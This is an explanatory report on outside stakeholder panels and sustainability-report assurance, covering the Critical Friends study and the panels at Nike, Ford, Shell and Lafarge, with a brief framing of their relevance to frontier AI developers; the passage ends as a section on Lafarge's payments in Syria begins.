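# Independent stakeholder panels as outside oversight of companies, and their use for frontier AI developers

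## What a stakeholder panel is and what assurance means

A stakeholder panel is a group of outside experts or stakeholder representatives appointed to examine a company and give an opinion that the company has agreed to answer. Stakeholders are the people and groups who affect a company or are affected by it, such as workers, customers, neighbours and investors. Companies began convening these panels in the early 1990s, at first for advice on environmental questions and later for comment on their published social and environmental reports. Lenders, regulators and legislators have since created their own panels, some with much stronger rights. Stakeholder panels are also relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because much of their important conduct is not visible to outsiders.

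The definition above follows the one in *Critical Friends* (Forstater, Dupré and colleagues, 2007), the main early study of the practice, with two differences. *Critical Friends* covers only panels that a company had invited, whereas a law or a loan agreement can also create a panel. It also counts merely publishing the panel's text as a response by the company. A duty to respond, in the stricter sense, requires the company to say publicly whether it accepts each recommendation, and why.

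### Boards, works councils, consultations and evaluators

A board of directors governs the company. Its members vote on strategy and carry legal duties, while panel members give opinions but do not make the decisions. Some stakeholders hold board seats. Forstater and colleagues note that employee representatives make up half of the supervisory board in German companies with more than 2,000 employees. Unlike panel members, these representatives have a director's powers and obligations.

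A works council represents one group of stakeholders, the employees who elect it. Under the European directive in force when *Critical Friends* appeared, a company needed a European works council if it had at least 1,000 employees in the EU and at least 150 in each of two member states. The council met top management at least once a year and could challenge managers who withheld information, but it could not bargain. By 2006, only about 35% of the 2,200 companies covered by the directive had set one up. A stakeholder panel usually has no such legal basis, and the company usually picks its members.

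A consultation is looser than a panel. The company holds interviews, workshops or public meetings and takes away what it finds useful, and it may owe the participants nothing further. A panel has an agreed output and normally has terms of reference, the document that sets its task, membership, access, confidentiality and outputs.

Two kinds of specialist remain, auditors and technical evaluators. An auditor checks a company's claims against evidence by a documented method. A technical evaluator tests a product or system, for instance by measuring whether an AI model will help a user with a dangerous task. An embedded evaluator does this work inside an AI developer, with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Evaluators can find out what a system does under test, but they have no particular standing to say whether the people affected would accept the risk. A panel of those people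 would be poorly placed to run the test.

### A claim, criteria, evidence and a conclusion

Assurance is an independent party's stated conclusion, based on evidence, about whether others can rely on a company's claims. Suppose a paper maker reports that it cut its water use by 10% last year. To judge that claim, an auditor needs criteria that settle which mills count, which year is the baseline, and how to adjust the total when the company sells a mill. The auditor then gathers evidence, such as meter readings, water bills and a visit to a mill or two. Finally, the auditor writes a conclusion about whether the claim meets the criteria, so that readers who cannot inspect the meters themselves can decide whether to rely on it. A guest's good impression after touring the mill is not assurance, because the guest has seen some evidence but has not tested a claim against criteria.

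Accountants have a general international standard for assurance work beyond the audit of past accounts. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) approved an early version in December 2003, and its *AI 3000 (Revised)* (2006) is the Malaysian edition of that text. Accountants give two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to a low level, then states positively that the figure is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, mainly questioning managers and looking for figures that seem odd, and words the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to light to suggest that the figure is wrong.

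At the paper maker, an auditor giving limited assurance might interview the employee who compiles the total and compare the total with those of earlier years. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would add more direct tests, such as tracing a sample of readings back to the meters and checking that the meters work. Reasonable assurance is still not a guarantee, because the auditor has checked only a sample.

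Readers often miss the difference. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), whose standards many companies follow in their sustainability reports, collected public comments on the draft when it last revised its basic text (GRI, 2021). Douglas Hileman, a consultant with experience of assurance work, warned in his comment that stakeholders rely heavily on the mere fact that someone gave assurance. He feared that providers would compete by selling weaker assurance at lower prices to companies whose readers cannot tell it is weaker. This is one practitioner's experience, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

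Assuring a report also doesn't mean approving the conduct it describes. The final GRI standard (GRI, 2021) distinguishes external assurance from activities that assess a company's performance, such as compliance assessments. An auditor can therefore give an unqualified conclusion on a report that accurately describes how a company polluted a river.

### Reporting things right, and reporting the right things

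Suppose the paper maker's water figure is correct, but people downstream care about what the mill discharges, and the company has left that out of its report. An auditor hired to check the water figure has no reason to object, but a member of the local fishing association would notice the omission at once. Whether a matter is important enough to the company or its stakeholders that a report must cover it is called the question of materiality.

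PwC's *Corporate responsibility reports* (2008), a short account of a survey of the accounting firm's own clients, says that the assurance provider can comment on whether a company is "reporting things right", and the panel on whether it is "reporting the right thing". Klaas van den Berg, who led PwC's sustainability work in the Netherlands, added that the two should not mix up their competences, or readers would become confused. PwC sells assurance and had an interest in keeping the two roles separate, but the warning is sound, because a reader who sees a panel's letter at the back of a report may well assume that somebody on the panel checked the numbers.

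In practice, the roles of auditor and panel overlap, because an auditor may also ask what a report leaves out. GRI expects an assurance provider to consider which information the company selected, as well as its accuracy, and to assess whether the report gives a comprehensive picture of the company's most significant impacts. According to the Impact Management Platform's *AA1000 Assurance Standard* page, assurance under that standard can cover a company's practices as well as its performance data. An auditor will usually look for omissions by examining how the company chose its topics, while a panel member can compare the list of topics with what they know from outside the company.

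A company or a law can also give a panel an auditor's powers. Assurance rights are a panel's rights to obtain evidence, test the company's claims against it and publish a conclusion. Without them, a panel can still issue an opinion statement, a published letter or report that may or may not rest on checked evidence. *Critical Friends* uses "assurance" both for work done under these rights and for opinion statements, and lists several panels as providing assurance when they provided only a letter. This looser usage was common at the time, but it hides whether a panel checked the company's claims against evidence, which readers need to know.

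### The AA1000 principles and the GRI standard

Panels that commented on reports needed criteria, and several took them from AA1000, a series of standards by AccountAbility, a London non-profit that later became a consulting firm. The 2003 assurance standard placed three principles (materiality, completeness and responsiveness) under a general commitment to inclusivity (AccountAbility, 2008). This was the edition available to Nike's report committee in 2004 and 2005. The 2008 revision introduced the better-known trio of inclusivity, materiality and responsiveness. It dropped completeness as a principle but kept it as a measure of how far a company had achieved the other three.

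Inclusivity means that stakeholders help work out the company's response to social and environmental questions. For the paper maker, the people downstream would need a regular way to take part in the discussion, and a single public meeting would not be enough. Materiality requires the company to identify the issues that will influence the decisions and performance of the company or its stakeholders. Responsiveness covers what the company does about those issues and what it tells the people concerned. AccountAbility (2018) added a fourth principle, impact, under which organisations should "monitor, measure and be accountable for" their effects on the world around them. The addition matters because a company could satisfy the other three principles with a good process and still have poor results.

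All of this leaves the company in charge. AccountAbility states in the 2008 text that an organisation is ultimately responsible for determining its material issues, and that accepting accountability to stakeholders does not oblige it to do everything they ask. A panel that applies these principles can say that the company chose its topics badly, but it cannot choose them itself.

GRI's standard, in force since January 2023, has even less guidance on panels, only a single sentence. The standard uses "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "can" for options. A company *should* seek external assurance for its report, and it *can* also convene a stakeholder or expert panel for views on its approach to reporting or advice on what to report. GRI sets no rules for choosing panel members, giving them access or responding to them, although it lists six qualities that an assurance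 provider should have.

In March 2021, GRI also softened its draft description of the panel's task from an external "review" of the company's approach to "views", without giving a reason. AG Sustentable, an Argentine consultancy, had asked for more guidance and argued that panels add more value than external assurance does, but GRI did not take up the request. The standard therefore allows a company to set up a strong panel, a weak one or none.

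### What *Critical Friends* found

AccountAbility and the French consultancy Utopies published *Critical Friends* in March 2007. It draws on the experience of nine companies: Areva, BP, BT, Camelot, EDF, Ford, Gaz de France, Nike and Vodafone. The researchers interviewed company staff and panel members. They also included a case study of the building-materials company Lafarge and brief notes on several other companies, including Shell.

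Forstater and colleagues describe three waves of stakeholder panels. In the early 1990s, companies wanted advice on particular environmental topics; the chemicals company Dow has had an environmental advisory council since 1991. In the mid-1990s, The Body Shop, Ben & Jerry's and a few fair-trade companies convened panels to review their "social audits", an early form of sustainability report. As reporting became routine, accounting firms and specialist consultancies replaced the panels with more rigorous and repeatable checks. The third wave came a few years before the study, when companies found that readers could accept a report as accurate and still distrust it as incomplete, and turned back to panels for help deciding what to cover.

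None of the panels the researchers identified had carried out detailed investigations to verify performance or audit data. Some companies had formally committed to respond, but none had agreed to be bound by a panel's judgment.

Opinions of panels were otherwise mixed. Company staff said that panels had helped them learn faster and given more influence to colleagues who wanted change. A corporate responsibility manager at Camelot, the British lottery operator, found it useful to have an outsider on a high-level panel making the same case as she did. Critics feared that a panel would placate them and replace stronger forms of accountability. Some panellists doubted that they had influenced strategy at all, since their meetings were not tied to the company's decision-making cycle. Aurèle Clémencin of Greenpeace France thought panels would be of interest only if they could block board decisions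 or if companies turned stakeholders' demands into precise roadmaps. The carmaker PSA Peugeot Citroën considered a panel but decided against one because it did not want to pick and choose between stakeholders.

AccountAbility and Utopies, which produced the study, were hardly neutral. They say in the foreword that they pioneered panels, convened them and sat on quite a few. Eight companies helped fund the study, including five of the nine it examined. Most interviewees had invested time or reputation in a panel, and the study had no comparison group of companies without one. The summary claim that "panels work" therefore deserves little weight. The two negative findings deserve more, because they went against the interests of everyone involved. Those findings describe the panels that the researchers knew of by early 2007, and later panels with other legal foundations may well differ.

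### Five questions for every panel

The study also offers a way to compare panels. It sets out design choices on scales that run from full corporate control to full autonomy for the panel. Regrouped, they yield five questions that apply to any panel, whoever created it:

1. Who appoints the members, and who pays them?
2. What may they see?
3. What do they publish, and who controls the wording?
4. What must the company do in reply?
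5. Did a decision change, or only a report?

The companies in the study generally chose the panel members, sometimes with help from the panel's chair or an outside facilitator. Most companies paid members, and the study's budget guide gives a usual figure of €1,500 to €3,000 per meeting. Camelot paid its panellists nothing, but one of its non-executive directors chaired the panel. Payment can compromise a member's independence, and so can an unpaid member's hope of future business with the company. Serving without pay is also harder for a small charity, which can less easily afford to lend its director for several days a year than a university can.

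Panel members' access ranged from information that was already public to strategic business plans. They usually had to agree to confidentiality in return, and those who could not tell their own organisations what they had learned found it harder to keep those organisations' trust. The nuclear company Areva kept even the names of its panellists secret, to protect the participating campaign groups from controversy.

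The test for publication is who has editorial control, meaning the power to decide what a published finding says. A company may have good grounds to remove a trade secret or a detail that would help a thief, but those grounds don't justify softening a criticism. Readers of the final text can't tell which the company has done unless the terms of reference state who may remove what. Most of the panels had agreed terms of reference, though not all of the companies published them.

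The fourth question distinguishes a company that only publishes a panel's letter from one that answers each point in it. A refusal with reasons can be more useful than vague agreement, because outsiders can dispute the reasons and check a year later whether they still hold.

The last question is the hardest to answer. A panel influences a report if the company discloses something it would otherwise have left out, and it influences a decision if the company acts differently and an outsider can trace the change to the panel. At EDF, the French electricity company, the study found no direct effect on strategic decisions, apart from a discussion of access to energy that changed what the company said by leading it to define a public position. At Gaz de France, the researchers credit the panel's discussions with leading top management to some critical decisions on preventing corruption and human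 rights abuses. They also note that in 2006 the company joined the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, an international scheme for openness about oil, gas and mining revenues.

The Gaz de France claim rests on a summary of the debates and interviews with two panellists and one company practitioner. The company may already have been moving in that direction. Settling the question would require a dated recommendation, a later decision that matches it, and some evidence that managers had intended otherwise. Few companies keep such records, and even fewer publish them.

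## Panels that review only the report: Nike, Ford and Shell

The narrowest kind of stakeholder panel comments on a company's sustainability report before publication but does not examine the company itself. Nike, Ford and Shell set up such panels in 2004 and 2005. Nike published enough about its first panel for an outsider to follow one review from start to finish.

### One review cycle at Nike

Nike had published no corporate responsibility report for three years when it convened its Report Review Committee. The company blamed a lawsuit, Kasky v. Nike, in which the Supreme Court of California ruled that a company's public statements about its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, like advertising, so critics could sue over false ones. Nike wanted its return to reporting to be credible, and it had seen the clothing retailer Gap use a similar committee.

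Two outside organisations, Ceres and AccountAbility, identified the members in consultation with Nike. Ceres, an American coalition of investors and environmental groups, also chaired the committee, and AccountAbility advised on the use of its own assurance standard. Nike's *Corporate Responsibility Report* (2004) lists nine people for eight seats, because one analyst replaced a colleague for the second meeting. They included the head of the international garment workers' federation, a labour-rights consultant, a professor of sustainable enterprise, a manager from BT and an official of the United Methodist Church's pension board. All served as individuals, for what Forstater and colleagues call a small honorarium plus expenses.

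The committee first met in September 2004, while Nike was still planning the report, so members could influence what it would cover. Nike used the advice of the committee and a wider stakeholder forum as one of five inputs to its list of topics. The others were its own impact analyses, its existing policies, its competitors' reports and the information its managers already used. Nike also included a few events from after the reporting year, some at the committee's request.

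In February 2005 the members met again, commented on a draft, and judged how well Nike had responded to their earlier suggestions. Nike then revised the text. The members later wrote that the company had made "significant improvements" at this stage, but they did not list them, so readers cannot tell which changes the committee prompted.

Finally, the committee wrote a public letter, which Nike printed unedited when it released the report in April 2005. The members applied the three tests in AccountAbility's 2003 standard. On materiality, they found that Nike had covered the main impacts of its brand and had rightly given most attention to workers in the supply chain. They were more critical on completeness, because Nike often gave figures for too few years to show whether anything was improving. On responsiveness, they credited Nike with engaging a range of stakeholders and setting some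 targets.

The committee members also made seven recommendations for later reports. They wanted Nike to cover subsidiaries such as Converse, which it had largely left out. Nike's subsidiaries together brought in about 11% of its revenue. The members also asked about sports marketing, athlete sponsorship and how Nike dealt with its "keenest critics". They wanted a plan for verifying data, which had been outside the committee's own remit. They described their task as looking at information that could be used to evaluate Nike's performance, "rather than comment on performance".

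Nike's reply was general and did not bind it to respond to the committee's feedback. The company said the feedback would inform decisions about future reports, and that it would develop a long-term strategy for assurance and verification in its 2006 financial year.

### The factory list

The most important disclosure that came with the report was a list on Nike's website of the names and addresses of all the factories approved to make Nike-branded products. Nike had counted 731 active ones in May 2004. It said it was the first company in its industry to publish such a list. A union or campaign group could now find out that a particular factory worked for Nike and take a complaint to the company.

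Forstater and colleagues give the list as an example of a business decision that a panel had informed. If they are right, the committee influenced more than the contents of a report. But since the autumn of 2000, Nike had been publishing the names of about 100 factories that made college-branded clothing, because colleges had asked it to. Each year it also gave its full list in confidence to the Fair Labor Association, which audits factories. Nike was therefore under pressure to disclose its factories several years before the committee existed.

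Nike also gave industry-wide reasons for the disclosure. In the company's press release (CSRwire, 2005), Hannah Jones, its vice president of corporate responsibility, presented disclosure as a step towards more efficient monitoring and shared knowledge. The committee members commended the decision in their letter but did not claim to have asked for it. AccountAbility, which co-produced the study that credits the committee, had helped choose its members. The committee may well have given Nike's managers some confidence to go ahead, but no dated recommendation shows that it did.

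Nike's two brand presidents acknowledged in the report that the factories still had problems with freedom of association, working hours, wages and harassment. Committee members welcomed the candour, but they could not tell from reading drafts whether any factory was improving.

The report improved Nike's standing with at least one research firm. KLD, which compiled share indexes for socially minded investors, had kept Nike out of two of them since 2001 because of its contractors' labour practices. It added Nike in July 2005 and linked the decision to the new report, according to the trade article *Gap and Nike Engage Stakeholders For Assurance Statements on Sustainability Reports*. Liz Umlas, the KLD analyst who covered Nike, had sat on the committee, which advised on the report but verified none of its data. This doesn't show that she did anything improper, but her employer treated a report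 she had advised on as a reason to view Nike more favourably.

### Ford and Shell

Ford modelled its 2005 committee on Nike's. Deb Hall of Ceres chaired it, the consultancy SustainAbility facilitated both committees, and Thomas Gladwin of the University of Michigan sat on both. Ford's committee was larger, with thirteen members, and more than 20 Ford managers and staff took part, from departments such as purchasing, safety and research. It started later in the process than Nike's, which had met before there was a draft. Ford's members commented on a draft at their first meeting. They met twice, kept in touch by email and teleconference, and wrote an opinion letter that Ford published. Ford did not ask them to check whether its data was accurate or complete.

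Krista Gullo, Ford's sustainability reporting manager, told Forstater and colleagues that bringing everyone together had sped up the report, including the analysis of which issues were material. But by early 2007 Ford had decided not to continue the panel. It had found the panel useful for building relationships but preferred to continue the discussions in a series of stakeholder meetings. This was a loss for outsiders, because such meetings need not end in a published letter. The study mentions no change in Ford's products or operations that came out of the panel.

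Shell's panel lasted far longer. The company set it up in 2005 as the External Review Committee, with five sustainability experts. Mark Weintraub, Shell's head of sustainable development, said that auditors had helped the company get its data systems in order, but that their checks brought diminishing returns as reporting matured and could even divert attention from more critical issues. Shell now wanted people who understood those issues to challenge it.

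By 2018 the panel, renamed the Report Review Panel, advised on the choice of topics, read two drafts, questioned Shell's experts and wrote a statement. Members could accept an honorarium. Shell also answered the previous year's recommendations in a table, and so came much closer to a duty to respond than Nike had in 2005. Shell's *Report Review Panel* page for 2018 lists eight recommendations beside the company's replies. A reader can check some of the replies. For example, when the panel asked for more information on water, Shell added a graph of its use of fresh and recycled water. Other replies are vague. When the panel asked for more balanced content, including difficult experiences, Shell answered that it had "carefully appraised" its case studies and commentary. Shell did not refuse any of the recommendations, but all eight, including "Improve navigation", asked only for a better report.

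The panel later had less text to review. Its members had suggested in 2018 that Shell could produce a more succinct report. In 2021 the company put more emphasis on data in the report and moved much of the background to its website, a change members noted in Shell's *Report Review Panel* statement on the 2022 report. In Shell's *Report Review Panel* statement on the 2023 report, they warned readers that they had no remit over the website and had reviewed nothing there. The panel was also not responsible for reviewing the data in the report.

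That statement appears to have been the panel's last. In March 2025 Shell published 100 pages of sustainability statements in its annual report, following the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD). With these in place, it retired its voluntary sustainability report after 27 years, according to its *Reporting centre* page. The page does not mention the panel, but the panel existed to review that report, so it very likely ended too. The World Business Council for Sustainable Development, of which Shell is a member, still reviews Shell's reporting in an annual benchmarking exercise, according to Shell's *Reporting standards and ESG ratings* page.

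### Aron Cramer's account from inside three panels

Aron Cramer, head of the sustainable business consultancy BSR, took part in three review panels in one year. He facilitated a later Nike panel with colleagues, chaired Shell's and sat on the one at the software company SAP. He believed the panels had improved the reports and helped the companies' leaders understand how outsiders saw them, but he did not claim that the panels had changed what the companies did.

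In Cramer's experience, panel members "always want to have the chance to influence policy". He thought this natural, because a company can publish a technically impressive report while doing little about sustainability, and few stakeholders want to spend their time praising such a report. He still advised companies that want a review of their report to say so at the start, and panel members to keep to that task. This avoids misunderstandings, but it also excludes the subject that members care about most. His observation could equally support giving panels a wider mandate.

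Cramer also said that panels had "little or no role" in traditional assurance and that everyone involved should make this clear. He was responding to auditing firms that had complained, at a GRI conference in Amsterdam, that the line between their work and the panels' was blurring. He recommended no more than five members, even if some important perspectives were missing, and enough time for real discussion with the company's decision-makers. He doubted that a panel meeting once a year could keep up with reports that companies updated continually online. Shell's panel later had a related problem when material moved to a website that it had no remit to review.

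### The charge of managerial capture

In 2001, before Nike's committee first met, David Owen, Tracey Swift and Karen Hunt argued in *Accounting Forum* that stakeholder engagement in social reporting was prone to managerial capture. They meant that managers take control of a process that is supposed to hold them to account and use it to manage their critics. Dialogue alone gives stakeholders no power to act on what they learn, so on this view real accountability would require changes in how companies are governed. In a 2005 article, Brendan O'Dwyer and Owen examined the assurance statements in prominent British and European reports and found that management had a large degree of control over the assurance process. This suggests that hiring a professional assurer does not remove the problem.

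Much about the three panels fits the criticism. The companies helped choose the members and set the scope, and Nike and Shell offered them honoraria. A small circle of people took part, with Hall and Gladwin involved at both Nike and Ford, and Cramer on three panels in one year. Nike's committee ended its letter by recommending the process to other companies. Cramer observed that panel members were much more likely to give a company the benefit of the doubt when they knew that its top executives took sustainability seriously and respected outside voices. Insincere executives who are good in meetings will also give that impression.

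The argument for these panels is that they catch omissions an auditor would miss. Nike's letter, which includes questions about athlete sponsorship and the company's dealings with its harshest critics, gives this some support. Shell's panel asked in 2017 for fuller disclosure on social issues, and the next year its members welcomed a more comprehensive section on human rights. These improvements help readers, but they do not answer the critics' point about power, because a company that dislikes its panel's questions can stop convening it. Ford ended its panel for other reasons, and nobody outside the company could have prevented it.

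### Statistical evidence on outside review

Case studies cannot show whether companies with outside reviewers disclose more than similar companies without them. *Sustainability reporting and assurance practices contribution to SDG disclosure* (Zampone and Guidi, *Meditari Accountancy Research*, 2024) examined this question using 299 large companies in the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme whose members report each year on their social and environmental efforts. The companies' answers to the scheme's questionnaire from 2017 to 2021 gave 1,015 observations, each covering one company in one year.

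The researchers measured the breadth and depth of companies' disclosure about the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals. For breadth, they counted the goals each company addressed, which averaged 11.1. For depth, they counted how many of six aspects each company reported on, such as its priorities, indicators and expected results. The average was 4.5.

In 31% of the observations, the company said that multiple stakeholders had reviewed its information. In 14%, it said that a "panel of peers" had done so. These peers were competitors and other companies in the same industry, so this was not a stakeholder panel. The researchers estimated how each practice was related to disclosure a year later, adjusting for the company's size, finances, board, country and industry. Standard errors, which indicate the uncertainty of each estimate, are in brackets.

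| Practice | Breadth (0 to 17) | Depth (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Review by multiple stakeholders | −0.05 (0.39) | +0.47 (0.13) |
| Review by industry peers | +0.71 (0.53) | +0.34 (0.18) |
| Assurance under a recognised standard | +1.07 (0.41) | +0.47 (0.14) |
| Assurance by the provider's own method | +0.63 (0.38) | +0.22 (0.13) |

Review by multiple stakeholders was associated with a depth score nearly half a point higher, about a quarter of the standard deviation between observations, but had no detectable relation to breadth. This does not fit well with the claim that outside reviewers mainly correct omissions, because one would expect companies to add missing topics after such a review. However, a count of goals is a crude measure of what a report leaves out, since a company can mention all 17 without saying anything useful about them.

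Zampone and Guidi's figures are too uncertain to establish their conclusion that review by multiple stakeholders improves depth more than review by peers does. The two estimates differ by 0.13, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.22 if the estimates are treated as independent, so chance could easily explain it.

A more basic problem is that the companies reported both the review and the depth of disclosure themselves, by ticking boxes on the same questionnaire. A company with a diligent reporting team might tick more boxes for both. The researchers used a one-year lag to guard against reverse causation, but a lag does not remove lasting differences between companies. They also estimated the effects of stakeholder review and professional assurance in separate models, so some of the apparent benefit of one may come from the other. The category "multiple stakeholders" could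 cover anything from a standing committee to a single workshop. Zampone and Guidi acknowledge that they studied disclosure, not companies' performance on the goals.

### How professional assurance took over

In the same sample, companies had assurance under a recognised standard in about 75% of the observations, more than twice the share with review by multiple stakeholders. In its 2008 client survey, PwC presented the panel and the auditor as partners with separate tasks. European law has since given the assurer part of the panel's task. Companies covered by the CSRD must have their sustainability statements assured, and the assurer must also examine how the company decided what to report. The companies must describe how they take stakeholders' views into account, but they need not convene a panel.

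As of October 2026, a common international standard written for this purpose is about to take effect. The IAASB, which also wrote the general assurance standard, issued ISSA 5000 in November 2024. It covers both limited and reasonable assurance of sustainability information, and applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, although assurers may use it earlier. For most companies with a calendar financial year, it will first apply to their reports on 2027. National regulators decide whether to make it compulsory.

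In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to limit the CSRD to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, and the EU adopted the change in early 2026. It also dropped a plan to require reasonable assurance later, so the compulsory check will remain limited assurance, which is weaker. Many companies that had been preparing to report no longer have to, though they can still publish a voluntary report and invite a panel to comment on it, as Shell did for nearly two decades.

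## A panel that meets the executives: Lafarge

Nike and Ford convened their committees to discuss a report. The French company Lafarge, then the world's largest cement producer, set up a panel in 2003 that also met its top executives every year to discuss the business. In 2013 and 2014, while the panel was still active, Lafarge paid armed groups in Syria, including Islamic State (ISIS), to keep a cement plant running. This makes the case a hard test of how much outsiders can learn about a company from its executives.

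### Members and meetings

By 2006 the panel had ten members, whom Utopies had helped recruit. They came from the European works council, an international federation of building workers' unions, the fund manager F&C, the conservation group WWF, the aid charity CARE and the UN Environment Programme, according to Lafarge's *Opinion of our stakeholders on the 2005 sustainability report* (2006). An architect and the heads of AccountAbility and Utopies also had seats. The tenth member was Alastair McIntosh, a Scottish ecologist who had campaigned for 13 years against a giant quarry on the Isle of Harris. Lafarge, which had inherited the quarry plan when it bought another company, dropped the plan in April 2004 and invited McIntosh onto the panel that October.

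McIntosh recorded his time on the panel on his website. Before accepting, he consulted fellow campaigners, and the director of one large environmental group warned him that companies had used such involvement as cover for what they did elsewhere. He joined on condition that he could still oppose Lafarge, would take expenses but no fee, and could tell his colleagues everything. The last condition proved hard to keep, and by 2010 he was saying little in public about his talks with Lafarge on new quarries, because the company's staff were exploring ideas and did not want him to hold them to any.

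At McIntosh's first meeting, in November 2004, seven panel members met the chief executive, Bernard Kasriel, and about 20 vice presidents. Lafarge had chosen the topic, sustainable building. McIntosh told the executives that he could not be certain how far sustainability shaped their planning, because nobody had shown the panel the strategic plan. Simon Zadek of AccountAbility had made the same point. The panel could question almost everyone who ran the company but could not check their answers against the plan.

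Forstater and colleagues describe the panel's yearly cycle. In November the panel discussed selected issues with the executives. Members then read the draft sustainability report, and some helped to write parts of it. In spring they met the sustainability team to work on the panel's published opinion, which Utopies drafted. Lafarge published the minutes of every meeting and let some members publish their own diaries, so outsiders could follow this panel more closely than most.

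The company later took members to some of its plants. After visiting a plasterboard factory in Germany, McIntosh told Lafarge that he had seen enough outstanding sites and wanted to see one with problems. The request was sensible because a company that picks the sites can show visitors only the good ones.

In their opinion on the 2005 report, the members stated that they did not verify data or give any assurance on performance. They still criticized Lafarge fairly sharply for admitting to worse results on safety and air emissions while hardly explaining the causes, and for reporting its acquisitions in China without discussing the social and environmental problems that came with them. McIntosh credited the company with accurately printing what the members thought.

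Lafarge's replies are harder to assess. Lafarge said it had designed its 2004 report to answer the panel's expectations, but the members wrote in the same report that the company had not addressed some of their recommendations, especially on long-term strategy. In the report on 2013, they thanked Lafarge for adding country-level information they had requested a year earlier. They also repeated a request that it compare its performance with competitors', and had to ask again the following year.

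### What disclosing a conflict of interest achieves

Lafarge supported several of the organisations whose people sat on the panel, including WWF, CARE and AccountAbility. Before it set up the panel, Lafarge was already a partner of WWF and was building relationships with CARE and the building workers' federation, so its support was not simply a reward for joining. But in 2009, while representatives of WWF and CARE were giving opinions on its reports, Lafarge signed new partnership agreements with both charities.

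The charities saw advantages in being both partners and panel members. François Jung-Rozenfarb of CARE told Forstater and colleagues that a partnership let his organisation talk to project managers and business units, while the panel gave it direct access to the chief executive when a problem remained. A charity that works with a company every week may well know more about it than an independent expert who visits twice a year, but it also has more to lose from an argument with the company.

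Lafarge published an annual statement of material interests that disclosed its links with panel members' organisations. Such a statement lets readers treat praise from a funded organisation with more caution, and it can deter arrangements that would be too embarrassing to publish. But it doesn't reduce the organisation's incentive to stay on good terms with its funder, and readers still cannot see which criticisms a member decided not to make. The problem is worse when a panel writes a collective opinion, as Lafarge's did, because outsiders cannot tell which contributions came from funded members.

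Utopies had been advising Lafarge on sustainability reporting while running the panel that commented on the reports. In 2005 it stopped giving that advice, partly to avoid a conflict of interest, and its director, Elisabeth Laville, became the panel's chair, replacing Lafarge's chief executive as moderator of the meetings. Ending the advisory work meant that Utopies no longer helped to judge its own advice, which disclosure alone would not have achieved. Utopies still recruited members, wrote the minutes, drafted the opinion and ran the panel's self-assessments, so it remained close to the company.

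The change in the chair did not last either. According to McIntosh, Bruno Lafont, Kasriel's successor as chief executive, chaired the panel's meeting in November 2009, and McIntosh expected him to do so again in 2013. An executive who chairs the meeting can decide how long the panel discusses an awkward subject.

Professional assurers can have a similar conflict. Lafarge credited Ernst & Young as the editorial team in its 2005 report, and a year later it published a report with assurance from the same firm. A reader would want to know how the firm had separated the two jobs, though doing both doesn't mean its conclusion was wrong.

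McIntosh was stricter about money than most panel members. He asked whether Lafarge would pay his office costs, about £40 a day for six days a year, and the company agreed, but he decided not to claim the money because critics could use it against him. He had also ruled out donations to charity. After he announced that he was leaving in 2013, Lafarge paid €10,000, unannounced, to a Glasgow charity he had helped to found. The charity accepted the money and put it towards a community kitchen. The gift came too late to affect any opinion he had written for the panel, and he disclosed it himself, but it could have led the remaining members to expect similar gifts when they left.

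### Executives who felt influenced

In a survey for the panel's self-assessment, nearly all the executives felt the panel had significantly influenced them on some issues, while most panel members said they could not yet judge. Forstater and colleagues present this as a gap in perception, but it does not necessarily mean that one group was right and the other wrong.

Neither answer settles whether the panel influenced the company. An executive may remember a persuasive argument for something the company was going to do anyway, or may be polite about a project that the chief executive supports. Even a sincere change of mind may not lead to a different decision. The members rarely saw how the executives used their advice after the meeting, so they lacked the information to judge the panel's usefulness, and their uncertainty is not evidence that it had no influence.

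Forstater and colleagues say the panel informed Lafarge's decision to announce a programme on sustainable construction. The members pushed for this repeatedly. But Lafarge itself had chosen sustainable building as the topic in 2004, so it was already interested before the panel gave most of its advice on the subject. In the report on 2006, McIntosh was still asking senior managers for a stronger lead.

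McIntosh's own record contains better examples. In his comment on the 2009 report, he urged Lafarge to seek the informed consent of communities near its quarries. During the year he also raised the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which includes a similar principle, and Lafarge recognised the declaration in its next report. That was a public commitment, however, and he names no quarry that Lafarge gave up or changed because of it.

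The panel also worked on the company's lobbying charter, published in 2010. McIntosh thought the charter included many of the members' points. Lafarge also credits Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, with supporting the drafting, so the panel was only partly responsible for the result.

Progress on mercury was slower. The members began pressing Lafarge in 2008 to monitor and upgrade plants with high emissions. They realised that none of them knew enough about mercury, and at WWF's suggestion the company added Frank Rose, a retired safety director from the chemicals firm ICI. Although the members had gained a say over who joined the panel, they could not make the company act faster, and five years later they were still complaining about a slow start.

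### EDF, BT, Camelot and Areva

Four other panels in *Critical Friends* handled independence and influence differently. EDF's panel had the one traceable effect already described, a public position on access to energy. The evidence for this effect comes from Claude Nahon, EDF's director of sustainable development, who said that the decision followed a panel meeting. She was also one of two EDF managers on the ten-member panel.

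BT's corporate responsibility team picked the members of its panel and set the agenda in consultation with the chair, the environmentalist Jonathon Porritt. BT still published the members' own review of the panel's effectiveness. Forstater and colleagues also report that members stepped in during a crisis over advertising complaints and helped address the underlying concerns. Laville sat on both BT's and Lafarge's panels, and Philippe Lévêque of CARE sat on Lafarge's and EDF's. Companies that recruit from such a small circle get experienced members, but those members may also want to be invited onto other panels.

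Members of Camelot's panel spent half an hour before each meeting without the chair, who was one of the company's directors, going through the agenda and adding issues of their own. The chief executive then joined them. This gave the members some independence, and Lafarge could easily have copied it.

Areva kept its panel members' names secret, so outsiders could not check who had a conflict of interest. But Areva did more than Lafarge to answer its panel. The members raised their questions and expectations at a first meeting, and the company published written responses before a second meeting about six months later. It then listed its commitments in its annual report. One anonymous member said the discussions led Areva to hold an internal seminar on human rights and join a business initiative on the subject in 2006.

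### The payments in Syria

Lafarge's plant at Jalabiyeh, in northern Syria, began production in 2010, shortly before the civil war. The company evacuated its foreign staff in 2012 and left Syrian employees to run the plant, according to Premium Times' *Lafarge, it's former executives convicted of financing terrorism*.

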